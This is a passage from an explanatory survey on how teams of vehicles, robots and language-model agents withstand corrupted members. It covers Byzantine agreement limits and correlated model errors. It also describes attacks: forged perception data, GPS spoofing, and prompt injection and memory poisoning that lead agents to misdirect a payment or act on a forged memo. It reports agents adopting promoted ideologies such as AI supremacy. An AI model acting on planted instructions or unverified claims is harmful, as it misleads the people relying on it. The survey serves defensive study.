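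In a driving simulator in which the victim reacted to what it detected, the attack caused unnecessary braking on 9 of 12 clear roads. When the attack made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the lane, the victim braked dangerously late in 4 of 10 runs. The effect was weaker on recordings from real roads, where the predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim in 7 to 11 per cent of cases, compared with 19 to 50 per cent in simulated traffic.

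The same researchers built a defence, PoseGuard, that compares the cars' features only around objects that could affect the victim's driving. It detected 58 to 84 per cent of the attacks in simulated traffic and about half on the real recordings, again with 5 per cent false alarms. If that rate applied to each frame, a car processing ten frames a second would average one false alarm every two seconds, so it would need to combine evidence from several frames before braking.

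An attacker who adapted to PoseGuard could probably evade it more often. PoseGuard works mainly because the attacker amplifies its own features to outweigh the honest cars' data. Without amplification, the attack still succeeded in 42 to 68 per cent of single-frame tests in simulated traffic, and PoseGuard detected only 9 to 15 per cent of the forgeries.

Trust scores use a sender's history as well as its latest message. A car whose reports often conflict with others' gets a lower score and less influence. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes a newer version that learns how consistent observations are between each pair of cars and gives suspicious partners less weight as attacks change. This approach makes sense if disagreement is a reliable sign of dishonesty.

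But honest cars can disagree too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, designed physical objects that lidar detects from some directions but not from others. One is a hollow structure with parallel panels that let laser beams through from one side and reflect them from another. An attacker places it so that most cars detect it but the targeted car does not. The defence then attributes the disagreement to the targeted car, even though that car reported truthfully.

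The attack made defences flag or suppress the honest car in up to 88 per cent of scenarios, without hacking a car or forging any messages. Average detection precision across all scenarios fell by at most 6 percentage points, so losing one honest partner was often tolerable. The attacker also needs to know the detector and the defence in advance to design the object. Tests with real lidar confirmed that such objects can produce the intended effect.

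Liu, Wang and colleagues propose that each car mark areas where its own data look doubtful, so that trust scores can ignore disagreements there. This reduced the attack's success by 35 to 100 per cent, depending on the defence and the setting. But an attacker can hide forgeries in the ignored areas. A more sensitive defence catches subtler forgeries but wrongly flags honest cars more often. Qingzhao Zhang worked on CAD, the vehicle-shifting attack and the false-blame attack, so much of this evidence comes from a small circle of researchers, although they have also shown how to break their own defence.

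### Forged and jammed satellite navigation

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out with noise, and the receiver then usually reports that it has lost its position. A spoofer instead transmits counterfeit signals, and the receiver reports a false position with no sign of an error.

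With more than four satellites in view, a receiver can run the same kind of residual check as a power grid. This can identify one faulty satellite. But if a spoofer forges all the signals to match one false position, they will pass the check, just as adding (1, 0, 1) does.

An autopilot can turn a false position into a dangerous movement within seconds. In a 2012 test at White Sands in New Mexico, Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas sent false signals to a hovering drone to make it register that it was rising. The autopilot responded by descending, and a safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. A ship's crew can make the same mistake more slowly. If the display falsely shows the ship drifting left, they steer right and leave the correct course. Ships also broadcast their positions to one another, so one ship's spoofed receiver can put false data on other ships'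 displays.

Interference is now common near war zones, but its role in a particular accident is often hard to establish:

- In May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. Windward, a maritime data company, linked the accident to satellite-navigation interference because tracking data showed the ship jumping between impossible positions. A human crew was in charge.
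- In June 2025, the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near the Strait of Hormuz during a period of heavy interference. The energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. Again, people were in charge, and interference may have played no part.
- On 31 August 2025, an aircraft carrying Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, flew to Plovdiv in Bulgaria. The Commission reported the next day that the aircraft had lost satellite navigation on the way. The pilots landed safely. The tracking service Flightradar24 found that the aircraft had reported good signal quality throughout, and Bulgaria's prime minister later gave a similar account. The case involved pilots and instruments, and it is doubtful whether serious jamming occurred at all.
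- Also in August 2025, a drone crashed in Estonia. Estonia's Internal Security Service considered it probably a Ukrainian drone that Russian jamming had diverted from a target in Russia. If so, this is the only one of the four cases in which a machine was navigating without a crew.

These cases show that interference reaches civilian traffic, and that investigators may disagree about what happened even when the signal records are public. None of them shows a group of autonomous agents making a bad joint decision because of false satellite data.

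#### What other sensors can add

An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation and calculates movement from them without any outside signal, so a spoofer can't reach it by radio. However, the unit's errors grow over time. A constant acceleration error $b$ causes a position error of $\frac{1}{2}bt^2$ after time $t$. With an error of 0.001 metres per second squared, that is 1.8 metres after a minute and 180 metres after ten. An inertial unit will therefore detect a spoofer that suddenly shifts a ship's reported position by a kilometre, but it may miss one that shifts it slowly. It also allows a vehicle to keep navigating for a while after jamming starts.

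A navigation system can compare camera images of the ground with a stored map, and its errors don't accumulate as long as it keeps finding landmarks. This method is far less useful over open water, in fog or above uniform terrain. Radar can measure the distance to a known coastline, and aircraft can use radio beacons on the ground. The need for such backups became clear at Tartu in Estonia in 2024, when Finnair suspended flights for about a month because the approach to the airport depended on satellite navigation. Flights resumed after the airport set up an alternative.

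A system can also check two satellite receivers against each other if it knows the distance between them. Receivers at opposite ends of a 200-metre ship should report positions 200 metres apart, but a spoofer with one transmitter usually makes both report nearly the same position. A test that expects the two positions to match would therefore accept the forged signals and reject the real ones.

In 2025, Europe's Galileo system began an operational service that lets receivers authenticate its navigation messages. This makes messages harder to forge, but it doesn't stop jamming, and an attacker may still be able to record genuine signals and replay them with a delay.

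### One cause, many sensors

Suppose a system takes a majority vote of three sensors, each of which fails 1 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors fail together about 0.03 per cent of the time. A shared cause that corrupts all three 0.1 per cent of the time would raise the rate of bad majorities to about 0.13 per cent, more than four times as high. With five sensors of the same type, independent failures would produce a bad majority only about 0.001 per cent of the time, but the shared cause would still corrupt all five 0.1 per cent of the time.

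Sensors can fail together from a shared cause even without an attacker. In November 2014, two sensors that measure the angle of the airflow froze at nearly the same position on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 near Bilbao. According to Germany's air accident investigators, the two false but matching readings led the flight computers to calculate that the aircraft was close to stalling and automatically push its nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots regained control by switching off some of the units that supplied the data.

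The limit of one half still holds in such cases, but a designer has to count how many sensors one event can corrupt, not how many are likely to fail separately. Using different software may not help if the physical information is the same. When Zhang, Zhang and Mao gave the attacker and the victim different detection networks, attempts to shift a vehicle's apparent position succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases, compared with 73.3 per cent when both used the same network. The software that let the two networks work together passed on the false position.

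Sensors that measure different physical quantities offer better protection than duplicate sensors, if the voting rule accounts for the differences. A ship might carry three satellite receivers, an inertial unit and a radar that measures the distance to the coast. If a spoofer fools all three receivers, the false position wins by three votes to two when each instrument gets one vote, but loses by two to one when each type of instrument gets one vote.

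## How many corrupted members can a group withstand?

A group whose members exchange unsigned messages can be sure of reaching a joint decision only if fewer than a third of them are Byzantine, because a Byzantine member can tell each of the others something different. The limit is higher, just under half, for sensors that report to one control centre, because the centre works from a single list of readings.

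### Three robots, one of them Byzantine

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved the limit in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) retold the problem as a story about Byzantine generals, which gave Byzantine agents their name. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and anyone, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the commander's order.

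Three members can't guarantee both conditions if one of them may be Byzantine and the others don't know which. Suppose robot A tells robots B and C whether to meet it in aisle 7 or aisle 8, and B and C then tell each other which aisle A named.

1. A is honest and sends "7" to both. C is Byzantine and tells B that A sent "8". B must go to aisle 7, because A is honest.
2. A is honest and sends "8" to both. B is Byzantine and tells C that A sent "7". C must go to aisle 8.
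3. A is Byzantine and sends "7" to B and "8" to C, who report this truthfully to each other. B has "7" from A and "8" from C, exactly as it did when C was Byzantine, so it goes to aisle 7. C has "8" from A and "7" from B, exactly as it did when B was Byzantine, so it goes to aisle 8.

The two honest robots end up in different aisles. More rounds of messages don't help, because a Byzantine robot can keep sending whatever an honest robot would send if it had received the other order.

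A fourth robot, D, solves the problem. A sends its order to B, C and D, they tell each other what they received, and each follows the majority of its three reports. If A is honest and D is Byzantine, B receives "7" from A, "7" from C and something arbitrary from D, so it goes to aisle 7. C does the same. If A is Byzantine, B, C and D are all honest, so they end up with the same three reports and choose the same aisle.

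In general, a group needs at least $3f+1$ members to tolerate $f$ Byzantine ones. For example, six robots can't tolerate two. If they could, three robots could each run the programs of two of the six. One Byzantine robot would then corrupt only two programs, so the three robots could reach agreement despite having one Byzantine member, which is impossible.

#### What signatures change

The three-robot argument works only if a Byzantine robot can misreport an order. A digital signature, a code that only the sender can produce but anyone can check, prevents this. C can't convince B that A sent "8" without a message that carries A's signature. If A signs both "7" and "8", B and C find out when they compare messages, and both go to an aisle fixed in advance for such cases. In a later note on the work of Pease and colleagues, Lamport writes that $2f+1$ members are enough when they use signatures,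 so three robots can tolerate one Byzantine robot.

This result requires messages to arrive by a known deadline. Without one, a robot can't tell a slow honest robot from a silent Byzantine one, so it can safely wait for messages from only $n-f$ of the $n$ members, and $f$ of those messages may still be false. Honest messages outnumber false ones only if $n-2f > f$, so the group again needs at least $3f+1$ members, even with signatures.

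### Averaging with the neighbours

Members of a large team often can't exchange messages with everyone. To agree on a speed or a meeting point, each agent can repeatedly average its own value with its neighbours' values. Plain averaging has no protection against a corrupted agent. If one agent keeps sending 100 whatever it receives, a connected team will gradually move to 100.

Heath LeBlanc and colleagues (2013) analysed a safer rule called W-MSR, short for weighted mean-subsequence-reduced. Each agent assumes that at most $F$ of its neighbours are Byzantine. It drops the $F$ highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$, and does the same with the lowest values below its own. It then averages the rest with its own value:

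$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_{j \in R_i(t)} w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

The set $R_i(t)$ contains agent $i$ and the neighbours whose values it kept at step $t$. The weights $w_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1.

Suppose a robot has the value 10, its neighbours send 9, 10, 11 and 100, and $F = 1$. The plain mean of all five values is 28. Under W-MSR, the robot drops the largest value above its own, 100, and the smallest below it, 9. With equal weights, the average of the remaining 10, 10 and 11 is about 10.3. An ordinary trimmed mean would give the same answer here, but a W-MSR agent never drops its own value, because that is the only value it knows did not come from a Byzantine neighbour. A robot at 9 with neighbours at 10, 10, 11 and 100 therefore keeps its 9, drops only the 100, and moves to 10.

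If no honest agent has more than $F$ Byzantine neighbours, honest values can never leave the range they started in. A Byzantine value above every honest one survives only if the agent has already dropped $F$ others at least as high, which would take $F+1$ Byzantine neighbours. But an attacker can still influence the result from inside the range. Four fully connected honest robots that start at 9, 10, 10 and 11 settle on 10 if they are alone, but on about 10.4 if a fifth robot joins and always sends 11.

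#### Which networks are safe?

Staying in range doesn't guarantee that the agents will agree. For example, eight robots are split into two groups of four, and each robot is linked to the other three in its group and to one robot in the other group. One group starts at 10, the other at 20, and $F = 1$. Every robot in the first group receives three 10s and one 20, and drops the 20. Every robot in the second group likewise drops the one 10 it receives. The groups stay at 10 and 20 forever, even though all eight robots are honest.

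To prevent this, the network must not contain two separate groups that both get too little information from outside. LeBlanc and colleagues call the property robustness, here a property of the network and not of the team's performance. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), who adapt the idea to language models in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, restate the definition. Let $N_i$ be the neighbours of agent $i$. A network is $r$-robust if, for every two nonempty groups $S_1$ and $S_2$ with no member in common,

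$$|N_i \setminus S_k| \ge r \quad \text{for at least one agent } i \in S_k, \text{ with } k = 1 \text{ or } k = 2$$

In other words, some agent in one of the groups has at least $r$ neighbours outside its group. The eight robots' network is only 1-robust, because no robot has more than one neighbour outside its group of four.

W-MSR brings the honest agents to a common value if the network is $(2F+1)$-robust and no honest agent has more than $F$ Byzantine neighbours. To see why, let one group be the honest agents with the highest value and the other be those with the lowest. By robustness, some agent in one of these groups has at least $2F+1$ neighbours outside its own group. At most $F$ of them are Byzantine, so at least $F+1$ are honest, and if the agent is in the top group, these honest neighbours all have lower values. The agent discards at most $F$ values lower than its own, so at least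 one remains and pulls its value down. An agent in the bottom group moves up in the same way, and the gap between the highest and lowest honest values closes over time.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Under W-MSR, four fully connected robots can tolerate one Byzantine robot among them although their network is only 2-robust. Four robots is also the minimum under the $3f+1$ bound when $f=1$. The limit on Byzantine agents applies to each robot's neighbours, so a large network can contain many if they are spread out, but two beside the same robot may be too many. Checking robustness directly is slow because even twenty agents form about 1.7 billion pairs of groups to compare.

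### Who counts as a member?

All of these limits assume that the group knows how many members it has. A group of ten robots can tolerate three Byzantine members. If the attacker also registers a robot that doesn't exist, four of the eleven members are Byzantine, and tolerating four requires a group of thirteen. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Signatures don't prevent it, because each invented member can have its own valid key. The attack also defeats the local limit in W-MSR if the invented members appear as neighbours of the same honest robot.

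Warehouse operators can count their robots and give each one a key before it enters the floor. Open networks of language-model agents are harder to protect because an agent may create helpers while it works. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of such systems, that a claim to tolerate a certain share of malicious members is incomplete unless the system defines who counts as a member and how new members inherit trust. If every helper gets a vote, one compromised agent that creates ten helpers has eleven votes. A designer could let helpers share their creator's single vote, but the system must then keep a reliable record of which agent created each helper.

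The number of Byzantine members can also grow during a task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that classical protocols assume this number is fixed and known, whereas a compromised agent may corrupt others. A group that starts within the tolerated limit may therefore exceed it before finishing the task.

### When honest members make the same mistake

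Agents that make the same mistake weaken a vote, just as sensors that fail together do. Suppose five agents are each wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.9 per cent of the time. Now suppose a common source, such as a false document that all five read, misleads every agent 5 per cent of the time, and independent mistakes bring each agent's total error rate to 10 per cent. The majority is then wrong about 5.1 per cent of the time.

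The correlation $\rho$ between the agents' errors shows how much independent evidence they provide. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the agents are always wrong together. If each of $n$ agents is right with probability $p$, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)$$

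For independent agents the variance is just $p(1-p)/n$. A correlated group therefore varies as much as an independent group of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

In the example with a common source, $\rho$ is about 0.47, so the five agents are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth only $1/\rho$, or about 2.1.

#### How often language models are wrong together

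*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

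Choosing models from different suppliers may therefore add less independence than a buyer expects. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that models with different pre-training lineages agreed on 43.9 per cent of shared errors, slightly more than the 42.0 per cent for models with the same lineage. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single model 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy added only 0.2 points.

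The newest models in these comparisons share more errors than the weaker ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The models were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Agents that run on the same model are nearly copies of each other. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), a market of ten such agents forecast correctly 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent.

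| Group | Members | Error correlation | Worth in independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters on one model (*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*) | 10 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Judges from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
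| Six leading models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The mixed group in the last row has the most independent evidence, but its votes aren't always the most accurate. On one test it was right 91.5 per cent of the time, against 93.3 per cent for the three leading models, probably because the small models were much weaker. On a second test, about the safety of responses, the mixed group scored 71.3 per cent against 68.0 per cent. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number measures lost information and doesn't predict the accuracy of a vote.

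Some of the reported correlations are also hard to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who always answer 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, so part of the correlation arises because the events are hard to predict.

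Voting can still help. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees of different models keep error correlation low enough for majority votes to work. This conflicts less with the other evidence than it seems to, because a vote can be more accurate than the average member without being more accurate than the best one. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the small open models were right 66 per cent of the time on average when they compared responses directly, and their majority vote was right 70.5 per cent of the time. That gain is useful when nobody knows which model is best for the task.

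Shared errors can also make a group easier to attack. Under the $3f+1$ bound, seven agents are enough to tolerate two Byzantine members, but if all seven use the same model, a single false document may mislead the whole group.

### Byzantine protocols for language-model agents

In classical fault-tolerant computing, honest machines run the same program on the same input and produce the same output, so a machine with a different output must be faulty. This doesn't hold for language models, because two honest copies can answer the same question differently. Agreement protocols still work, because they don't depend on how a member arrived at its value, but ordinary software should run them rather than the models.

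*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests whether models can reach agreement by discussion. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had 50 rounds to settle on one of the honest agents' starting numbers. The agents had no preference about which number was chosen. Only 41.6 per cent of the 600 runs without a Byzantine agent ended in valid agreement. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 per cent of runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8 per cent. When there are no Byzantine agents, a few lines of code could solve the task every time, for instance by having every agent choose the lowest number.

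When the instructions mentioned that Byzantine agents might be present, the larger model's success rate fell from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent, even though every agent was honest. It fell further when one to four Byzantine agents were added to eight honest ones. The groups rarely settled on a false value and mostly ran out of time. Berdoz and colleagues tested only two small models from one family and one Byzantine strategy, so stronger models may well do better.

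#### Trusting the most confident agent

By contrast, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports correct decisions when six of seven agents are Byzantine. Its method, CP-WBFT, attaches a confidence score to every answer. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if it has a higher score than its own, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. One version gets the score by asking the model how confident it is, and the other trains a small classifier to estimate from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right.

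The tasks were ten arithmetic word problems and ten questions from XSTest, a test for exaggerated caution in language models. On the XSTest questions, an agent counted as right if its response was appropriate. With the classifier and a fully connected network, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14.3 to 100 per cent on both tasks. When the agents stated their own confidence, the share rose from 70 to 90 per cent in arithmetic but only from 25.7 to 30 per cent on XSTest.

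These results don't overturn the $3f+1$ bound, which concerns members that may do anything. The "Byzantine" agents here were weaker models that tried to answer correctly, and Zheng and colleagues chose the questions because the weaker models tended to fail them. An agent can also work out an arithmetic answer for itself, which it can't do with a commander's order. The experiment mainly shows that one good model can prevail over six poor ones if an honest signal distinguishes them, but a real attacker would falsify that signal by reporting full confidence.

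#### Scoring the answers oneself

Lee, Yun and colleagues tested that attack, along with a defence called Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC). In SAC, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself and ignores the confidence they report. Among the answers that score below its own, it drops up to $F$ of the lowest, then rewrites its answer using the rest. SAC resembles W-MSR, but it filters answers by score instead of numerical value and drops only from the bottom.

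Most tests used seven agents. Four ran on a strong model, two ran on a weaker one, and one was an attacker that sent a weak model's answers with a reported confidence of 1. In the hardest test, on problems from the HMMT mathematics contest, four agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and three were attackers. $F$ was 3 throughout, and the agents exchanged answers for six rounds. The table gives results for fully connected groups, and its last two columns show how often the majority of all seven agents was right at the end.

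| Task | Strong model | Strong agents before discussion | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 43.0% | 80.0% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 83% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500, 500 mathematics problems | Qwen3-4B | 68% | 47.2% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% | 0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT mathematics contest | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10.0% | 93.3% |

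CP-WBFT collapsed because one agent with false confidence could win over all the others. SAC largely preserved the strong agents' performance, and on MATH-500 the group did somewhat better than they did alone. On HMMT, however, six rounds of discussion with three attackers lowered the group's score to 93.3 per cent. An immediate majority vote would have scored 100 per cent, because four of the seven agents had the right answer to every problem before the discussion. SAC also needs $n(1+2T)$ model calls for $n$ agents and $T$ rounds, or 91 calls in the seven-agent tests, whereas an immediate vote needs seven.

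SAC also has a network condition, but it is weaker than W-MSR's. Lee, Yun and colleagues require $(F+1)$-robustness, which ensures that every agent keeps at least one neighbour's answer and that the filtering doesn't split the network. It doesn't ensure that the agents converge or that the answers they keep are right. An overconfident agent may score correct answers below its own and discard them. The attackers also sent ready-made answers from a weak model, whereas an adaptive attacker would write a wrong solution that the other agents are likely to score highly. Three attackers among seven agents is already more than the classical bound allows.

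### Agreement on a false answer

A group can meet both conditions for Byzantine agreement and still agree on something false. Suppose robot A is honest, but a faulty sensor makes an empty aisle 7 look blocked. A tells the other three robots that the aisle is blocked, and they all accept this, so both conditions are met. A signature would prove only that the message came from A.

The guarantee is weaker still when honest members start with different answers, as language-model agents often do. A sound protocol will keep an answer that all honest members share at the start. Otherwise, a standard protocol guarantees only that the honest members end with a common answer, which may come from a Byzantine member.

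Even a unanimous vote can be wrong. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1 per cent of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. Each item's correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the judges also shared errors on items where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed.

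A minority may also be right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but 15 random guesses on a question with four options would include the right one about as often. The group can use a correct minority answer only if it has a way to check answers, for example by looking up the statute.

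## How does a false input spread among language-model agents, and what stops it?

A false statement spreads when one agent accepts it and passes it on in a form that the next agent has less reason to doubt. If an agent stores the statement, it can keep affecting decisions after the source is gone. Defenders can block a false statement at several points as it spreads, but removing it afterwards is much harder.

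### From a web page to a payment

Suppose a company uses three language-model agents to manage business travel. One reads suppliers' web pages, another plans trips and maintains their shared memory, and the third pays invoices. The company owes money to Northstar Travel.

1. An attacker publishes a web page claiming that Northstar now collects its payments through a firm called Harbor Clearing. The reading agent finds the page while comparing hotel prices.
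2. The reading agent sends the planner a summary that lists the prices and mentions the new payment arrangement. It leaves out the address of the page.
3. The planner trusts the reading agent, so it adds a line to the shared memory: pay Northstar's invoices through Harbor Clearing.
4. A week later, the page has disappeared. The payment agent looks up Northstar in the shared memory, finds the line and sends the money to Harbor Clearing.

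None of the agents does anything obviously strange, but a stranger's claim becomes a colleague's report in the second step and a standing rule in the third. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two company names in a simpler example, where a single agent reads an imported note and later names the wrong recipient in an expense summary.

The attack works only if every step does. Suppose the reading agent passes the claim on with probability 0.8, the planner stores it with probability 0.7, the payment agent retrieves it with probability 0.9 and then acts on it with probability 0.6. The chance of a wrong payment is

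$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 \approx 0.30$$

A defence that halves any one of these probabilities halves the overall probability to about 15 per cent. But an attacker who tries ten such pages, each with an independent 15 per cent chance, will succeed at least once about 80 per cent of the time.

### Getting false content into memory

The web page in the example makes a false factual claim. An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means placing text in a document so that a language model treats it as an instruction. When the instruction is to remember something, the result is memory poisoning.

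In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested this on assistants that store facts about their users. Their attacker controls a document that the user gives to the assistant, but can't see the assistant's memory or take part in later conversations. To find an injection that worked in many documents, they used one language model to propose versions and another to explain why some failed.

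Assistants running on GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8 per cent of cases, and those running on Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more resistant, storing only 15 of the 200 false memories meant to change how an agent uses its tools.

A stored memory has no effect until the assistant retrieves it. Many systems retrieve the entries closest in meaning to the user's new request, so an attacker can phrase a false memory to resemble questions the user is likely to ask. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested the full attack, from the document to the later behaviour, on assistants that use a separate program to manage their memory. The attacker succeeded in 41.0 to 73.9 per cent of conversational tests, and in up to 66 per cent of tests in which an agent used tools for a task close to the attacker's goal.

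In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite at the first stage. They tested Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents that keep their standing instructions in ordinary text files. Outside content rarely made the agents overwrite those files, even though GPT-5.5 was one of the four models tested. The type of memory probably explains much of the difference. A personal assistant is supposed to record new facts about its user all the time, whereas a coding agent seems to treat its instruction files as more privileged. The evidence for this resistance is also more limited, because Gadgil and colleagues tried such attacks only in an initial exploration and focused mostly on what happens next.

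Once malicious instructions were in the files, they could affect the current session and later ones. An attacker may not need to trick the agent into writing these instructions, because people often copy instruction files from public collections. Anyone who copies such a file adopts every instruction in it.

In MemHarmBench, Wang, Feng and colleagues exposed an agent to a malicious rule, then removed the source and gave the agent a normal task in a new session. When an agent had stored a rule from outside content, the rule changed its later decision in 59 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the system. On average, in 56 per cent of cases the agent made the attacker's choice while completing its task with no visible anomaly. Checking only whether the task was completed would therefore miss most of these attacks. The first session explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention,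 which makes it easier to plant a rule, but the 59 to 76 per cent range includes only cases in which the agent had already stored one.

All three studies tested agents working alone. In a team with shared memory, one successful write can affect every member that retrieves the entry.

### Spreading through messages and articles

Agents can also spread false content by persuading each other. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example by Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024). In it, an adversary spread manipulated knowledge through a simulated group chat and disrupted the group's work on a multiple-choice test.

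In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to recruit others. They put six agents to work on a shared software project for 30 turns each. One had instructions to promote an ideology and could only send private messages. The others could also write files, run commands and keep notes in memory. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its final notes clearly advocated the ideology.

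A harmless passion for protecting whales spread more easily than harmful ideas such as AI supremacy. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible to the idea of AI supremacy, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune. More capable models may therefore be safer, although these models differ in many other ways. Agents with no task or identity of their own were more susceptible. The researchers used an automated search over many generations to find effective instructions for the first agent, so the results show what a persistent attacker can do, not how often such ideas arise on their own. The researchers call the risk real but currently limited.

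False facts may spread more easily than strange ideologies. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 540 invented false claims that a named thing belonged to a larger category. The claims ranged from highly plausible to impossible. A few agents, the fabricators, promoted a claim in messages and in articles on a simulated web. In every round, each honest agent searched that web, read its neighbours' messages and consulted its private memory, then accepted the claim, rejected it or remained uncertain. It then updated its memory and, if it had accepted the claim, published a supporting article that other agents could find and treat as evidence by the next round.

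In the worst case, 96.0 per cent of honest agents had accepted a false claim by the end, but they had little evidence against it. The web began with accurate background pages, which were unlikely to refute a claim invented later. Acceptance is more worrying for the impossible claims than for the plausible ones, which might also have fooled a careful person with the same search results.

Emergence AI, an American company, ran a much longer experiment with eight virtual towns of ten agents each. According to Inc. Russia, seven towns each ran on a single model and the eighth on a mixture of models. Most towns lasted 16 days, but the one running on Grok 4.3 died out on the fourth day, so only seven faced the first attack. Between days four and seven, the researchers sent the agents links to a malicious page and messages containing malicious instructions.

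Agents in all seven towns recognised the threat and warned others, but some continued to interact with the content. In several cases, agents saved it to long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried the malicious link again about 46 hours after the attack ended.

On day ten, every agent saw a forged memo claiming that people were preparing a law to shut down their town. No town checked the memo before its agents began to act on it. The town running on Gemini passed a "heritage" law within 78 minutes, and over the next five days it approved several constitutional amendments, including one that abolished the central bank. In the DeepSeek town, several agents checked the claim and published a denial after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false claim kept circulating. A third attack gave agents access to other agents' private memories, and Techno-Science reports that no town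 resisted all three attacks. With only one town for each model, the differences between towns could easily be due to chance.

### Do more links help or harm?

The structure of a multi-agent system affects how far one agent's errors spread. Huang and colleagues tested six existing systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation. In each system they made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages.

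| Structure | How messages flow | Systems | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | One way, from each agent to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7% |
| Flat | Both ways between equals | Camel, SPP | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | Several agents discuss, and a higher-level agent oversees the answer | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the strength of hierarchical teams to redundancy. In MAD, for example, two agents debate the answer and a judge decides, so if one debater is faulty, the judge still sees the other's answer. In the chains, by contrast, only the faulty agent wrote code.

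Some of the hierarchical systems' advantage over the other structures may come from the tasks. Both hierarchical systems did all four tasks, while Self-collaboration and SPP handle only programming, where faulty agents did the most damage (an average loss of 22.6 per cent, against 4.7 per cent in translation).

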